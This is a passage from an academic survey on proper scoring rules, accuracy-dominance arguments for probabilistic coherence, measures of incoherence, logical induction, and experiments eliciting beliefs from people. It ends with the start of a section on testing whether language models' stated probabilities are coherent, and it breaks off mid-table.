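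The nearest coherent reports also change if some propositions matter more than others. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) allows different weights for different propositions. If Ruth's loss on A counts double, the nearest coherent reports are 0.5 for both propositions, which cuts her weighted loss from 0.81 to 0.75 whether A is true or false. The theorem therefore guarantees that some coherent report is better than hers under each rule, but which one depends on the rule. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) uses this guaranteed gain to explain why someone repairing incoherent credences should move them to the nearest coherent ones, provided that the same kind of divergence measures both nearness and inaccuracy.

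All these scores add up losses event by event. Richard Pettigrew announced a proof that didn't need this assumption, but Nielsen found mistakes in it and supplied a correct one. At about the same time, Pruss (2021) proved the result by a different method in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*. This version of the result allows a rule to score a whole set of credences together, as long as the rule is strictly proper and its losses vary continuously across the coherent forecasts.

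#### Scoring rules with jumps

Continuity matters more than additivity. Schervish and colleagues construct a discontinuous rule and test it on the same credences as Ruth's. The rule adds a penalty of 0.5 to the Brier score when the report is on the wrong side of one half. A report of exactly 0.5 counts as below one half. The rule is still strictly proper, because an honest forecaster is already on the side she thinks more likely to be right.

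Under this rule Ruth loses 1.15 if the bridge opens and 0.95 if it doesn't. A coherent pair that leans one way incurs the penalty twice when it is wrong, so it loses more than 1.5 in one of the two cases. The even pair, 0.5 and 0.5, loses 1 in both cases, which is better than Ruth if the bridge opens and worse if it doesn't. So no coherent pair loses less than Ruth's in both cases.

However, another incoherent pair does better. Reports of 0.55 and 0.65 lose 1.125 and 0.925. Lowering both reports a little more helps again, until the report for A reaches 0.5, where the charge moves to the other case and the gain disappears. Ruth can improve on every pair before that point, so she never reaches a best pair this way.

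She can also use a lottery that reports (0.501, 0.499) with probability 0.4 and (0.499, 0.501) with probability 0.6. Both pairs are coherent, and her expected losses are about 1.10 if the bridge opens and 0.90 if it doesn't. Schervish and colleagues prove that if forecasters may randomise, every incoherent forecast has a higher loss in every state than some forecast or lottery, even when the strictly proper rule has jumps. They assume only that losses have a lower limit and that the loss doesn't jump at a perfect forecast.

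*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss 2021) identifies which jumps in a scoring rule can leave incoherent credences undominated. Each coherent pair can be plotted as a point, with its loss if the bridge opens on one axis and its loss if it doesn't on the other. Under the rule above, the points approach (0.5, 1.5) as the report for A falls towards one half, and start again near (1.5, 0.5) once it has passed one half. The only coherent pair on the straight line between these two points is the even one, at (1, 1). Ruth's losses are slightly higher in both cases than those on an empty stretch of that line, so no coherent pair does better than her in both cases. Lotteries between coherent pairs fill the stretch, so some lottery has a lower expected loss than Ruth's in both cases.

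Pruss proves that for rules with finite losses, only gaps like this can prevent dominance. If there are none on the side facing lower losses, every incoherent forecast is dominated by some coherent one. If there is a gap, the incoherent reports can be scored, consistently with the rest of the rule, so that at least one is undominated. Many jumps leave no gap. Suppose a rule adds a heavy penalty for reporting exactly 0 when the event happens. A forecaster can avoid the penalty by reporting 0.0001, with almost the same losses that a report of 0 had without the penalty, so incoherent forecasts are still dominated.

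The theorem is secure for a finite list of events and an ordinary scoring rule, but it doesn't carry over easily to infinitely many possibilities. Pruss reports in *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism* that no strictly proper rule exists for probabilities that are defined on all subsets of an infinite space and required to be only finitely additive. The proof assumes the axiom of choice.

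### What an incoherent agent would report

Whether one report dominates another doesn't depend on Ruth's credences, but she uses them to choose her report, and she can do so in several ways.

She might weight each possible loss by her credence in the outcome that brings it. Under the Brier score, this made the forecaster with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain look coherent, and it does the same under every other strictly proper rule. If the rule charges g₁(x) when the bridge opens and g₀(x) when it doesn't, her weighted loss from reporting x for A is

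0.6 g₁(x) + 0.7 g₀(x) = 1.3 × [(0.6/1.3) g₁(x) + (0.7/1.3) g₀(x)].

The bracketed part is the expected loss of a coherent forecaster whose credence in A is 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46. Multiplying it by 1.3 doesn't change which x is best, so every strictly proper rule leads Ruth to report 0.46 for A and likewise 0.54 for not-A. A person with credences of 0.3 and 0.35 would give the same two reports, as would a coherent person with credences of 0.46 and 0.54. Nobody could tell from the reports whether the credences added up to 1.3, 0.65 or 1.

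Reports rescaled like this happen to beat Ruth's real credences under the Brier score, losing 0.580 in one outcome and 0.426 in the other. But rescaling can also increase the loss. Someone with credence 0.1 in A and 0 in not-A would rescale to certainty in A, and would lose 2 instead of 1.01 if A were false.

Ruth might instead take one question at a time. Asked about A, she gives weight 0.6 to its being true and 0.4 to its being false, without consulting her credence in not-A. Strict propriety covers this calculation, so her best report is 0.6. Asked about not-A, she uses weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and reports 0.7. The score now elicits both of her credences, even though they are incoherent.

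Reporting her credences honestly makes her total loss 0.045 higher than if she reported 0.45 for A and 0.55 for not-A, whether or not A is true. By her own credences, however, lowering the report for A from 0.6 to 0.45 raises her expected loss by 0.0225, and so does lowering the report for not-A from 0.7 to 0.55. She therefore rejects each change when she considers it on its own. She accepts the bets in a Dutch book for the same reason, since she evaluates each bet separately although together they guarantee a loss.

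Pruss calls the third method a level set integral. He designed it so that people with some incoherent credences could make decisions without ever preferring an option that is sure to be worse. With two outcomes, the value of an option is its worse result plus the credence in the better outcome times the improvement that outcome would bring. A report for A above one half does better if the bridge opens, so Ruth weights that case at 0.6 and the other at 0.4. The best such report is 0.6, with a Brier loss of 0.24. A report below one half does better if the bridge doesn't open, so she weights that case at 0.7 and the other at 0.3. The best such report is 0.3, with a loss of 0.21. She therefore reports 0.3 for A, half her actual credence.

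| How Ruth weighs the two outcomes | Report for A | Report for not-A | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By her credence in each, 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 1 |
| By her credence in the event asked about, and 1 minus that credence | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| By a level set integral, under the Brier score | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

Strict propriety has no implications for an incoherent agent until someone specifies how she computes expectations, because its definition covers only agents with credence p in an event and 1 − p in its negation. Reports of 0.6 for an event and 0.7 for its negation are good evidence of incoherence, at least if the forecaster understood the questions. Reports that add up to 1 are much weaker evidence that the underlying credences add up to 1.

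### Norton's objection and the replies to it

Many philosophers read the dominance theorem as an argument that rational credences must obey the probability axioms. They say that nobody should keep credences that are sure to be less accurate than a known alternative. Norton (2017), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, objects that the argument is circular because the choice of scoring rule already assumes the conclusion.

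Part of his case is the rescaling calculation. He says a Brier score rewards people with incoherent credences for lying and reporting coherent ones. He thinks this is harmless when the forecasters are known to have coherent credences, as the meteorologists Brier had in mind were assumed to. It is a problem in an argument meant to show that credences should be coherent.

Norton also shows that the result depends heavily on the formula for loss. If each report's loss is its distance from the outcome raised to some power other than 2, and there are at least three possible outcomes, the reports that score best are no longer probabilities, even if the power is 2.01 or 1.99. With three outcomes and the third power, for example, reports of one third for each have a total loss of 0.370 whichever outcome happens, while reports of 0.414 for each lose only 0.343, so the incoherent forecast dominates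 the coherent one. With 28 outcomes and the fourth power, the best equal reports are one quarter each, which add up to 7. Norton concludes that closeness to the truth settles very little by itself, and that philosophers derive probabilities from it because they choose a scoring rule that already favors them.

With only two outcomes, as in Ruth's case, every power above 1 still favours reports that add up to 1. So this part of the objection needs an example with at least three outcomes.

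Joyce's reply starts from cases where certain credences are clearly reasonable. Someone who knows that a die is fair should have credence 1/6 in each face, and under a good measure of accuracy she shouldn't expect other credences to be more accurate. Under the cubic rule, she does. If any set of probabilities could be the known chances of something, then a good measure must let every coherent believer expect her own credences to do best, which is more or less strict propriety. Norton answers that this requirement favors coherent believers. A rule that meets it for all of them can't do the same for anyone else, and he sees no neutral reason to start with the probabilities.

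Norton's remark about lying is weaker than the rest because it depends on Ruth weighting the outcomes by 0.6 and 0.7. With those weights, a ticket that pays 1 whether or not the bridge opens would be worth 1.30 to her. Norton points out in a footnote that a sum like this isn't a proper expectation, since the expectation of a constant should be that constant. So misreporting is rewarded only if the believer uses a calculation that Norton doesn't accept as an expectation. If Ruth takes one question at a time, she has no reason to lie.

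Pruss rebuilds the objection without that weakness. He imagines a philosopher who thinks that some incoherent credences are rational and who has a workable way of making decisions with them, such as the level set integral. The usual argument for propriety is that a rational person shouldn't expect different credences to be more accurate than her own. This philosopher applies that principle to everyone she counts as rational, including Ruth. If some coherent credences were sure to be more accurate than Ruth's, any sensible way of making decisions would lead Ruth to prefer them, which would violate the principle. So no scoring rule can satisfy the extended principle and also give the dominance result. The philosopher may reasonably respond by rejecting the further conditions on the rule that the theorem needs.

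Those conditions are open to question. Campbell-Moore and Levinstein showed that strict propriety follows from weak propriety if losses are continuous, add up event by event, and always fall when credences move towards the truth. Pruss doubts the last assumption. Suppose you have credence 0.5 in heads and in tails, and a head injury lowers your credence in tails to 0.49. If the coin lands heads, your credences are now closer to the truth, but it isn't obvious that the injury has improved them.

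Pruss also doubts that the inaccuracy of a set of credences is the sum of the losses on each claim. In his example, Alice has credence 0.9 that Bob is 77, Darin has credence 0.9 that Bob is 27, and they give the same credences to all the less specific claims about his age. If Bob is 76, Alice seems closer to the truth, and if he is 26, Darin does. But the difference between their total losses is the same in both cases, so the totals can't reflect how close each came.

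These examples make it hard to claim that accuracy alone forces everyone to be coherent. They matter less for elicitation, where the person running the scheme chooses a rule for its practical effects and doesn't have to persuade a sceptic that it is the only correct measure of accuracy. Norton's calculation still matters to her, because it shows that she may be paying forecasters to make their answers coherent.

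### Measuring how incoherent someone is

Ruth's credences are badly incoherent, while credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.41 in its negation are only slightly so. The usual measures of incoherence are how much money an opponent could be sure to win by betting against the agent and how far the agent's credences are from coherent ones.

The betting measure of incoherence is the sure loss from a Dutch book. Ruth will pay 1.30 for two tickets, one on A and one on not-A, that together return 1, so she loses 0.30. The measure needs a limit on the stakes, because an opponent who sold her a thousand of each ticket would win 300.

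*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) measures the incoherence of a set of credences by its distance from the nearest coherent set. This distance is the sum, over all the events, of a function that gives the dissimilarity between two probabilities for the same event. The paper gives conditions under which there is exactly one nearest coherent set. If the function is the absolute difference, Ruth's credences have more than one, because any coherent pair that gives A a credence between 0.3 and 0.6 is a total of 0.3 away from hers.

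| Measure of Ruth's incoherence | Amount | Nearest coherent credence in A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sure loss with a stake of 1 on each ticket | 0.30 | None picked out |
| Sum of absolute differences | 0.30 | Anything from 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Sum of squared differences | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| Divergence for the logarithmic score | 0.095 | 0.445 |

If incoherence is measured by a distance that comes from a strictly proper score, the amount of incoherence is a loss that the person could have been sure of avoiding. For Ruth, it equals the reduction in loss computed earlier. For larger sets of events, it is the least by which her loss would fall.

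The measures can disagree about who is more incoherent. Compare Ruth with Tom, who has opinions about ten unrelated bridges. For each bridge, his credences in its opening and in its not opening add up to 1.05. An opponent who can stake 1 on each ticket is sure to win 0.50 from Tom and 0.30 from Ruth. But the sum of squared differences is 0.0125 for Tom and 0.045 for Ruth, because squaring makes many small errors count for less than one large one. Dividing the sure loss by the total stakes also ranks Tom as less incoherent, at 0.025 against Ruth's 0.15. Anyone who reports a single figure for incoherence therefore has to say how it handles the number of propositions and the size of the bets.

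#### Whether getting closer to coherence helps

The dominance theorem guarantees Ruth a gain if she becomes fully coherent, but it leaves open whether she gains anything by becoming less incoherent. In *Why Be (Approximately) Coherent?* (2018), Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel argue that people who can't be fully coherent have a reason to get closer to coherence if doing so brings them a larger share of its benefits, mainly accuracy and protection from sure losses. Whether it does depends on the direction they move in and the measure of closeness.

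If Ruth moves halfway along the perpendicular, to 0.525 and 0.625, her sure loss to an opponent falls from 0.30 to 0.15. Her Brier loss falls to about 0.616 if the bridge opens and 0.416 if it doesn't, which is three quarters of the reduction she would get by moving the whole way. Each further step along this path lowers all three figures.

Now suppose she leaves her credence in A at 0.6 and lowers her credence in not-A to 0.5. The sum is only 1.1, so she is much less incoherent, and an opponent can win only 0.10. But if the bridge doesn't open, her loss is 0.61 instead of 0.45. Even if she became perfectly coherent, with credences of 0.3 and 0.7, her loss would be 0.98 instead of 0.65 if the bridge opened. Becoming more coherent guarantees more accuracy only when the credences move towards a suitable coherent point.

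Staffel builds on this approach in her book *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), where she argues that the ideal of coherence matters to ordinary thinkers because they can get some of its benefits by approximating it in the right way. That seems right, but someone in Ruth's position usually lacks what she would need to do this. The perpendicular is easy to find for two propositions, but for many, the main difficulty is working out which combinations of truth and falsehood are possible.

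### Limits on what bounded agents can do

The probability axioms require credence 1 in every logical truth, however long its proof, and forbid giving a statement a higher credence than something it implies. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. If the laws of arithmetic count as fixed, a coherent person must also have credence 0 or 1 in the claim that the millionth decimal digit of π is a 7. Most people would say about 0.1, which is sensible but incoherent in the strict sense.

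The dominance theorem also applies to credences about mathematical facts, such as whether a given digit of π is a 7. Under squared-error scoring, someone who reports 0.1 loses 0.01 if the digit isn't a 7 and 0.81 if it is. The correct report, 0 or 1, loses nothing, and because only one answer is logically possible, that report is certain to do better than 0.1. The theorem guarantees that a better report exists, but she would have to compute the digit to find it, and she may not have time.

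Finding the nearest coherent credences can be hard even in plain logic without arithmetic. It requires knowing which combinations of truth and falsehood are possible, and thirty statements have more than a billion combinations. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (1988) that deciding whether a list of probabilities for logical formulas is coherent is NP-complete. A coherent list of n probabilities always has a short proof of its coherence, which is a distribution over at most n + 1 combinations, but finding that distribution can be as hard as any problem whose answers are easy to check. For example, if every formula has probability 1, the list is coherent only if all the formulas can be true together. Nobody knows a method that decides this quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that there isn't one.

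This result concerns the worst case. Checking Ruth's two credences takes one addition, and many larger sets have enough structure to be easy to check. Coherence is harder to maintain when an agent has opinions on thousands of related matters. In arithmetic, no computer program can assign coherent probabilities to all sentences while giving the standard axioms probability 1, however long it runs on each sentence.

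#### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, proposes a standard for such agents. It treats an agent's credences as prices in a market that opens every day. A share in a sentence costs the agent's current credence in that sentence and pays 1 if the sentence is true. A separate process proves more and more theorems, gradually showing which combinations of sentences are possible.

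Traders can buy and sell shares at the posted prices. Each trader is a strategy that a computer can carry out in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of days. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. The agent satisfies the logical induction criterion if no such trader exploits the market.

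De Finetti's betting test is much stricter than the standard for logical inductors, because an agent fails it if even one set of bets against the agent is sure to win. A logical inductor may fail de Finetti's test every day, as long as it avoids mistakes that an efficient trader could keep profiting from. If its prices for A and not-A stayed at 0.6 and 0.7, a trader could sell it one share of each every day, collect 1.30 and pay out 1. The trader's winnings would grow without limit and without risk, so the prices can't stay there.

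Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that meets the criterion. It simulates a growing collection of traders, limits how much each can lose, combines them into one large trader, and sets each day's prices so that this trader can make almost no profit. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist.

Several attractive properties follow from the criterion:

- The price of each sentence settles down over time, and the final prices are coherent.
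- If a computer can quickly generate a series of provable sentences, the prices approach 1 as the series goes on, often long before the market has seen the proofs.
- If no efficient method can predict the later digits of π better than chance, the price of the claim that a far-off digit is a 7 approaches 0.1.

Most people's opinion about the digit therefore counts as reasonable, although it violates the probability axioms. A strictly proper score would also elicit it truthfully from an agent who takes one question at a time. This may be the most natural way for a limited agent to answer, since she doesn't have to check how the claim relates to everything else she believes.

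Logical induction has two drawbacks as a model of real agents. The algorithm is far too slow to run on anything useful. The criterion also concerns only the long run, so changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether an agent meets it. An agent could have Ruth's credences for a thousand years and still qualify, provided it eventually corrected them. An elicitor therefore can't use the criterion to decide how much incoherence is acceptable in a forecast made today.

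## Experiments that elicit beliefs from people

Economists often pay people to state probabilities, although nobody is fully coherent and many people may have no exact credence to state. To test whether a payment scheme produces truthful reports, an experimenter has to know what the participants believe. So experimenters usually tell participants the chance of an event, say 80%, and then ask how likely it is. A participant who understands the question and trusts the experimenter should have a credence of 0.8, so any other report needs an explanation.

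### Paying with a chance of a prize

If an experimenter pays participants according to the Brier score, those who dislike risk have a reason to misreport. Suppose a participant earns $8 minus $8 times her Brier score and believes an event is 80% likely. If she reports 0.8, she earns $7.68 if it happens and $2.88 if it doesn't. Reporting 0.7 earns her $7.28 or $4.08, which is safer. Someone who values money by its square root, a common model of risk aversion, does best by reporting about 0.74.

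In *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, Hossain and Okui (2013) fix the size of the prize, so a participant's report affects only her chance of winning it. She wins if her loss is smaller than a randomly drawn number. With the Brier score and a random number between 0 and 1, her chance of winning is 1 minus her loss. Because only two payoffs are possible, her attitude to risk shouldn't matter, and reporting truthfully should give her the best chance of the larger one. In Hossain and Okui's experiments, reports were closer to the true probabilities under this rule than under money payments based on the Brier score.

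### Telling participants how the rule pays

The binarised rule became the standard choice, and most studies that used it gave participants numerical information about the payments. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether this information helps. They recruited about 300 undergraduates in Pittsburgh and assigned about 60 to each version of the experiment. In each of ten rounds, the computer picked a red urn or a blue urn, and participants were told the chance that it had picked the red one. They reported this chance on a slider, then reported it again twice after seeing balls drawn from the urn. The prize was $8, and two of the ten rounds counted for payment.

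The experimenters told everyone that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning. The versions differed in what else participants learned:

- Full information: the screen showed the chance of winning in each case for every report they considered.
- Calculator: participants also had a tool that combined the two chances into one.
- Description: participants read how the computer decides who wins, but saw no figures.
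- Feedback: participants saw their chance of winning only after each round.
- No information: participants knew only the size of the prize and that accuracy paid best.

The table covers the first report in each round, which participants could get right by repeating the chance they had just read. Any other number counts as a false report.

| Version | False reports, all chances | False reports when the chance wasn't 50% | Reports pulled towards 50% when the chance wasn't 50% |
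| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full information | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| Description | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| No information | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |
| Feedback, first two rounds | 21.7% | 20.0% | 3.1% |
| Feedback, last two rounds | 34.2% | 40.6% | 8.7% |

Participants reported less truthfully when they knew more about the payments. Only 15% of those with full information were truthful in every round, compared with 50% of those with none. The average false report under full information was off by 17 percentage points, which is too much to be a slip of the mouse. People who knew nothing about the payments mostly trusted the experimenters, and only one of the 60 asked to see the details afterwards.

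The payments do little to discourage a false report. If a participant knows there is an 80% chance that the urn is red, she wins the prize 84% of the time by reporting 0.8 and 83% of the time by reporting 0.7, a difference worth 8 cents. But reporting 0.7 raises her chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue, and lowers it only from 96% to 91% if it is red.

Danz and colleagues then removed the question about belief. They offered 162 participants a choice among 11 pairs of lottery tickets with the same payments as the binarised rule, and a known 20% or 30% chance that the red ticket would count. Most people didn't choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning. About half in the 20% case, and 38% in the 30% case, chose a pair whose two tickets were more alike than those in the best pair.

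The bias can also change a study's conclusions. In an earlier experiment on competition, men were more confident than women that they had come first in a group of four, which helped explain why more men chose to be paid by tournament. Danz and colleagues repeated the experiment with 147 students. Without information on the payments, men's credence in having come first was 15 percentage points higher than that of women who performed equally well. With the information, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. Nobody knew the participants' true credences, but the difference between the two versions shows that at least one set of reports was wrong.

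### Rival explanations for false reports

Risk aversion was the traditional explanation for reports that lean towards 50%. It doesn't explain these results well, because the binarised rule is meant to remove its effect and because participants' measured attitudes to risk didn't predict how often they misreported. That measurement came from a few choices at the end of the session, so it could have missed a weak connection.

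Some participants probably misunderstood the rule. To see that an honest report gives the best chance of winning, a participant has to weight the chance of winning under each urn by the chance of that urn, then add the two results. The calculator did this for them and removed the pull towards 50%, but false reports remained common. Danz and colleagues estimate that about 38% of the false reports under full information, for chances other than 50%, came from the task itself, 25% from failing to combine the two chances, and 37% from something else about the payments. This division is rough, and some of the last 37% may also be misunderstanding, because the calculator helped mainly people who did well on a test of careful reasoning.

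Others seem to have wanted the same chance of winning whichever urn the computer picked. A report of 0.5 gives a 75% chance either way, and several participants wrote afterwards that this was why they stayed near 0.5. A forecaster who follows gamma-maximin behaves similarly if her credence is imprecise. Suppose she is told that the chance is 80% but half suspects a trick, so her credence covers everything from 0.6 to 0.9. Under the binarised rule, her chance of winning is 1 minus the Brier loss, so she reports 0.6, the point in her range nearest to 0.5. The experimenter records a false report, although the forecaster has done what her credences and decision rule recommend.

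The experimenter sets the chance in these designs but doesn't control what participants believe about it. Danz and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they call a report "false" for clarity, without assuming that every participant believed the stated chance. Distrust can't easily explain the whole pattern, though, because participants without information on the payments repeated the stated chance much more often. They may have been just as suspicious, but they didn't know how to hedge their reports.

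Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) suggest that people tend to give answers near the middle of a scale. They found this tendency in a setting where they could rule out the payment rule and hedging as causes. A general habit like this would also affect people who know nothing about the payments, but in Pittsburgh those people hardly showed it.

### Replications and a disagreement

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the Pittsburgh data and confirmed the pull towards 50%. This makes an error in the analysis unlikely, but it doesn't show whether other people would behave the same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned to ask 140 people at a conference about the odds in the UK National Lottery, but only 8 took part, too few to learn anything from.

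The most informative challenge comes from Healy and Kagel's *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, which tested 307 participants over Zoom, both alone and in teams of two. Teammates had to agree on a number by text chat, so the researchers could read the transcripts for evidence of what the teammates believed and whether they tried to game the payments.

Healy and Kagel compared the binarised rule with a price list. The price list has 100 rows, each offering a choice between $8 if the event happens and a fixed chance of $8, which rises from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. The participant names the row at which she would switch from the bet to the fixed chance, and the computer picks one row at random and carries out her choice. If she believes the event is 60% likely but switches at 50%, she gets the option she likes less whenever the computer picks a row between the two.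 She can see this without combining probabilities, so the price list needs weaker assumptions than the binarised rule.

Most individuals answered easy questions correctly under both methods. When asked for the chance of drawing red from a jar with 12 red balls out of 20, 96.6% gave the right answer under the binarised rule, 91.7% under the price list, and 92.1% with no information on the payments. For a fair coin, the corresponding figures were 84.8%, 91.5% and 93.7%. The chats contained few signs of deliberate misreporting, though slightly more under the binarised rule.

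Healy and Kagel then paid 60 more participants by the unsquared distance between report and outcome, which isn't a proper score. For the jar, a participant who reports 60% wins the prize 52% of the time, while one who reports 100% wins it 60% of the time. Nearly 90% of individuals still reported 60%, and so did every team.

If people also report accurately when honesty costs them money, then accurate reports under a proper score, in any study, are poor evidence that the score motivated them. Healy and Kagel suggest that people dislike lying, and the reports of the Pittsburgh participants who knew nothing about the payments support this. In both experiments, most people seem to have started out honest, so the payments had more room to reduce honesty than to increase it.

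It is less clear why the payments did so much harm in Pittsburgh and so little in Ohio. Participants in Pittsburgh clicked on a slider and watched the payment figures change, while those in Ohio typed a number. Healy and Kagel's easy questions also had answers of 50% and 60%, which left little room for a pull towards 50%. Danz and colleagues estimated that reports moved 29% of the way to 50% when the chance was 20% or 80%, but only 15% of the way at 30% or 70%. The choice of questions can't be the whole explanation, because about a quarter of the Pittsburgh reports were false even when the chance was 50%. After an online version with five treatments of about 100 people each, Healy and Kagel concluded that the results depend on the interface. They recommend explaining the payments in the instructions and leaving them off the screen where people answer.

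In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the binarised rule and a method like the price list to asking people for their beliefs without rewarding accuracy. According to the summary in 190 Research Blog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, both paid methods took longer and were harder to follow, and neither improved accuracy. The binarised rule led to systematically larger errors than simply asking. People who were good with numbers made fewer errors under the other paid method but not under the binarised rule.

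### Whether people have an exact credence to report

People who can repeat "80%" from a screen may have no precise probability in mind for questions that matter to them. In an abstract for a talk at the University of Queensland, Healy wrote that participants in the chat study made mistakes and "often don't formulate a precise belief". In the transcripts, one team settled on 55% for a fair coin because one member said 50 and the other 60. Another team, asked how likely it was that students at a good university would know the capital of Australia, moved from 90% to 100% after trying numbers in the payment calculator. Teams under the binarised rule experimented with the calculator in this way much more often on hard or subjective questions than on easy ones.

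A chat transcript shows what two people were willing to write to each other, not necessarily what either believed. Still, it suggests that for some questions people came up with a number partly because of the payment scheme, which was meant to elicit a belief they already had.

Danz and colleagues also doubt that participants have exact credences, and they suggest asking easier questions. If a theory predicts that people change their behaviour when their credence in an event passes 30%, the experimenter can ask only whether they think the event is more than 30% likely. Someone with a credence of [0.6, 0.8] can answer without inventing a number. Someone with a credence of [0.2, 0.4] still can't, because the interval includes 30%, but far fewer people have this problem.

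A price list might also help to distinguish imprecise credences from carelessness. Healy shows in *ExpEcon Methods* that a price list gives an overall chance of winning equal to half the chance from the binarised rule, plus one half if the event happens. Written as a loss, this is half the lower-end score of Seidenfeld and colleagues, so a gamma-maximin forecaster should switch at her lower probability. If her credence in rain is [0.2, 0.4], she switches at 0.2 for rain and at 0.6 for no rain, and the sum falls short of 1 by the width of her interval. Under the binarised rule she reports 0.4 and 0.6, which sum to 1 and so look precise. The test works only if she considers each list separately, because she does best with 0.4 and 0.6 if she considers both together. A shortfall could also mean that she dislikes betting on uncertain events.

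### Using intervals and coherence to improve forecasts

If imprecise credences carry information, using them should improve group forecasts. Lyon (2017), in *Vague Credence*, asked 350 American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk about 30 future events, including political developments, album sales and the Academy Awards. For each event, participants gave a lower probability, an upper probability and a best guess. Everyone earned $1 regardless of accuracy.

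Lyon then averaged the best guesses, weighting each person's by 1 minus the width of her interval. Suppose Ann's best guess is 0.8 with an interval of [0.7, 0.9], and Bob's is 0.5 with an interval of [0.2, 0.8]. Ann's weight is 0.8 and Bob's is 0.4, so the group forecast is 0.7 instead of the plain average of 0.65. Across the 30 questions, this weighting improved the group's Brier score by an average of 7.64% (95% confidence interval 4.20% to 11.07%). Using the midpoints of the intervals instead of the best guesses improved it by only 4.82%. People's best guesses seem to contain information that their intervals leave out, although the evidence for a difference between the two methods is fairly weak.

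Lyon takes this as support for the idea that a narrow interval indicates more specific evidence. Another explanation is that narrow intervals tend to go with extreme guesses. An interval centred on 0.95 can't be wider than 0.1, so the weighting favours guesses close to 0 or 1 and pushes the group forecast away from the middle. That would improve the score whenever plain averages are too cautious, even if the width of an interval didn't reflect the evidence behind it. The flat fee also gave participants no reason to choose the ends of their intervals carefully, which probably makes the size of the improvement more impressive.

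Giving some forecasters more weight than others can make the group's forecast worse, so it needs data to justify it. In the example, giving Ann extra weight lowers the group's Brier loss from about 0.12 to 0.09 if the event happens, but raises it from about 0.42 to 0.49 if it doesn't.

Moving incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent ones always lowers their total Brier loss, so experiments are needed only to measure by how much. The theorem that guarantees this doesn't show whether people who report coherent forecasts are also more accurate on other questions.

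Experimenters also have to be careful about what they count as incoherent. In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy cites work by Leo and Stelnicki that compares asking how likely a random person is to cooperate with asking what percentage of people cooperated. Healy writes that the binomial distribution links the two answers in theory, but people's beliefs don't follow it. Under that distribution, if each of ten people independently has a 60% chance of cooperating, the chance that exactly six do is about 25%.

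But a coherent person can depart from the binomial distribution if she is unsure how cooperative people are in general. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that everyone has a 90% chance of cooperating and that everyone has a 30% chance. Her credence that a random person cooperates is still 0.6, but her credence that exactly six out of ten do is only about 0.02. Coherence requires only that she expect six cooperators on average. A test that counted every departure from the binomial distribution as incoherence would misclassify some people whose credences obey all the probability axioms.

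## Tests of whether language models' stated probabilities are coherent

A language model may have no credence to report truthfully, so researchers often test the weaker condition that its answers to related questions obey the probability axioms. These tests don't require knowing the right answers, because they only compare the model's answers with each other.

### Three ways to read a probability from a model

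The simplest method is to ask for a number. The number that the model writes, such as 70%, is its stated probability.

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and draws one. After asking a yes-or-no question, a researcher can also look up the probability of "yes", or ask the same question a hundred times and count how often the model writes "yes".

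If a model answers in one word, the share of "yes" answers across repeated samples should roughly match the token probability of "yes". With a token probability of 0.7, a hundred answers will usually include between 60 and 80 "yes" answers. The two measures can differ a lot if the model reasons before it answers, because the token probability then depends on one piece of reasoning, while the share averages over many.

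A language model's stated probability can differ from the probability it gives to an answer token. Suppose a forecaster thinks rain is 70% likely but must answer yes or no when asked whether it will rain. She will say yes every time. A model that predicts her words well should therefore give the token "yes" a probability near 1, but write "70%" when asked for a number.

Token probabilities can also conflict with logic, because they are assigned to strings of words and not to the facts that the strings describe. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) describes a language with only four sentences: p, not-p, an unrelated q, and "p or not-p". If a model gives a quarter of its probability to p, a quarter to q and none to not-p, only half is left for "p or not-p", even though that sentence must be true. Researchers reduce this problem by looking only at the probabilities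 of "yes" and "no" after a question and rescaling them to add up to 1. But rescaling doesn't make the answers to different questions consistent with each other.

A single stated probability can also depend on chance. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* reports that when models judge the same event repeatedly, their answers vary most if the average is in the middle of the scale and least if it is near 0 or 1. People's answers show the same pattern.

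### A statement and its negation

The most common test asks about a claim and its negation separately, and checks that

P(A) + P(not A) = 1.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, applied it to two systems. Jev, a closed model from TypeSafe, returns a probability instead of text. Qwen3.8-27B is a language model that anyone can download. The researchers switched off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning and read its probabilities both from the first token and from the numbers it wrote.

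The test used 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three. In 100 of them, the question was whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each label was covered by two separate requests, one asking whether it applied and the other whether it didn't, which produced 480 pairs of answers. The last two columns of the table count pairs in which both probabilities were above one half or both were below it.

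| System and reading | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum | Pairs off by more than 0.1 | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 19.0% | 31 | 1 |
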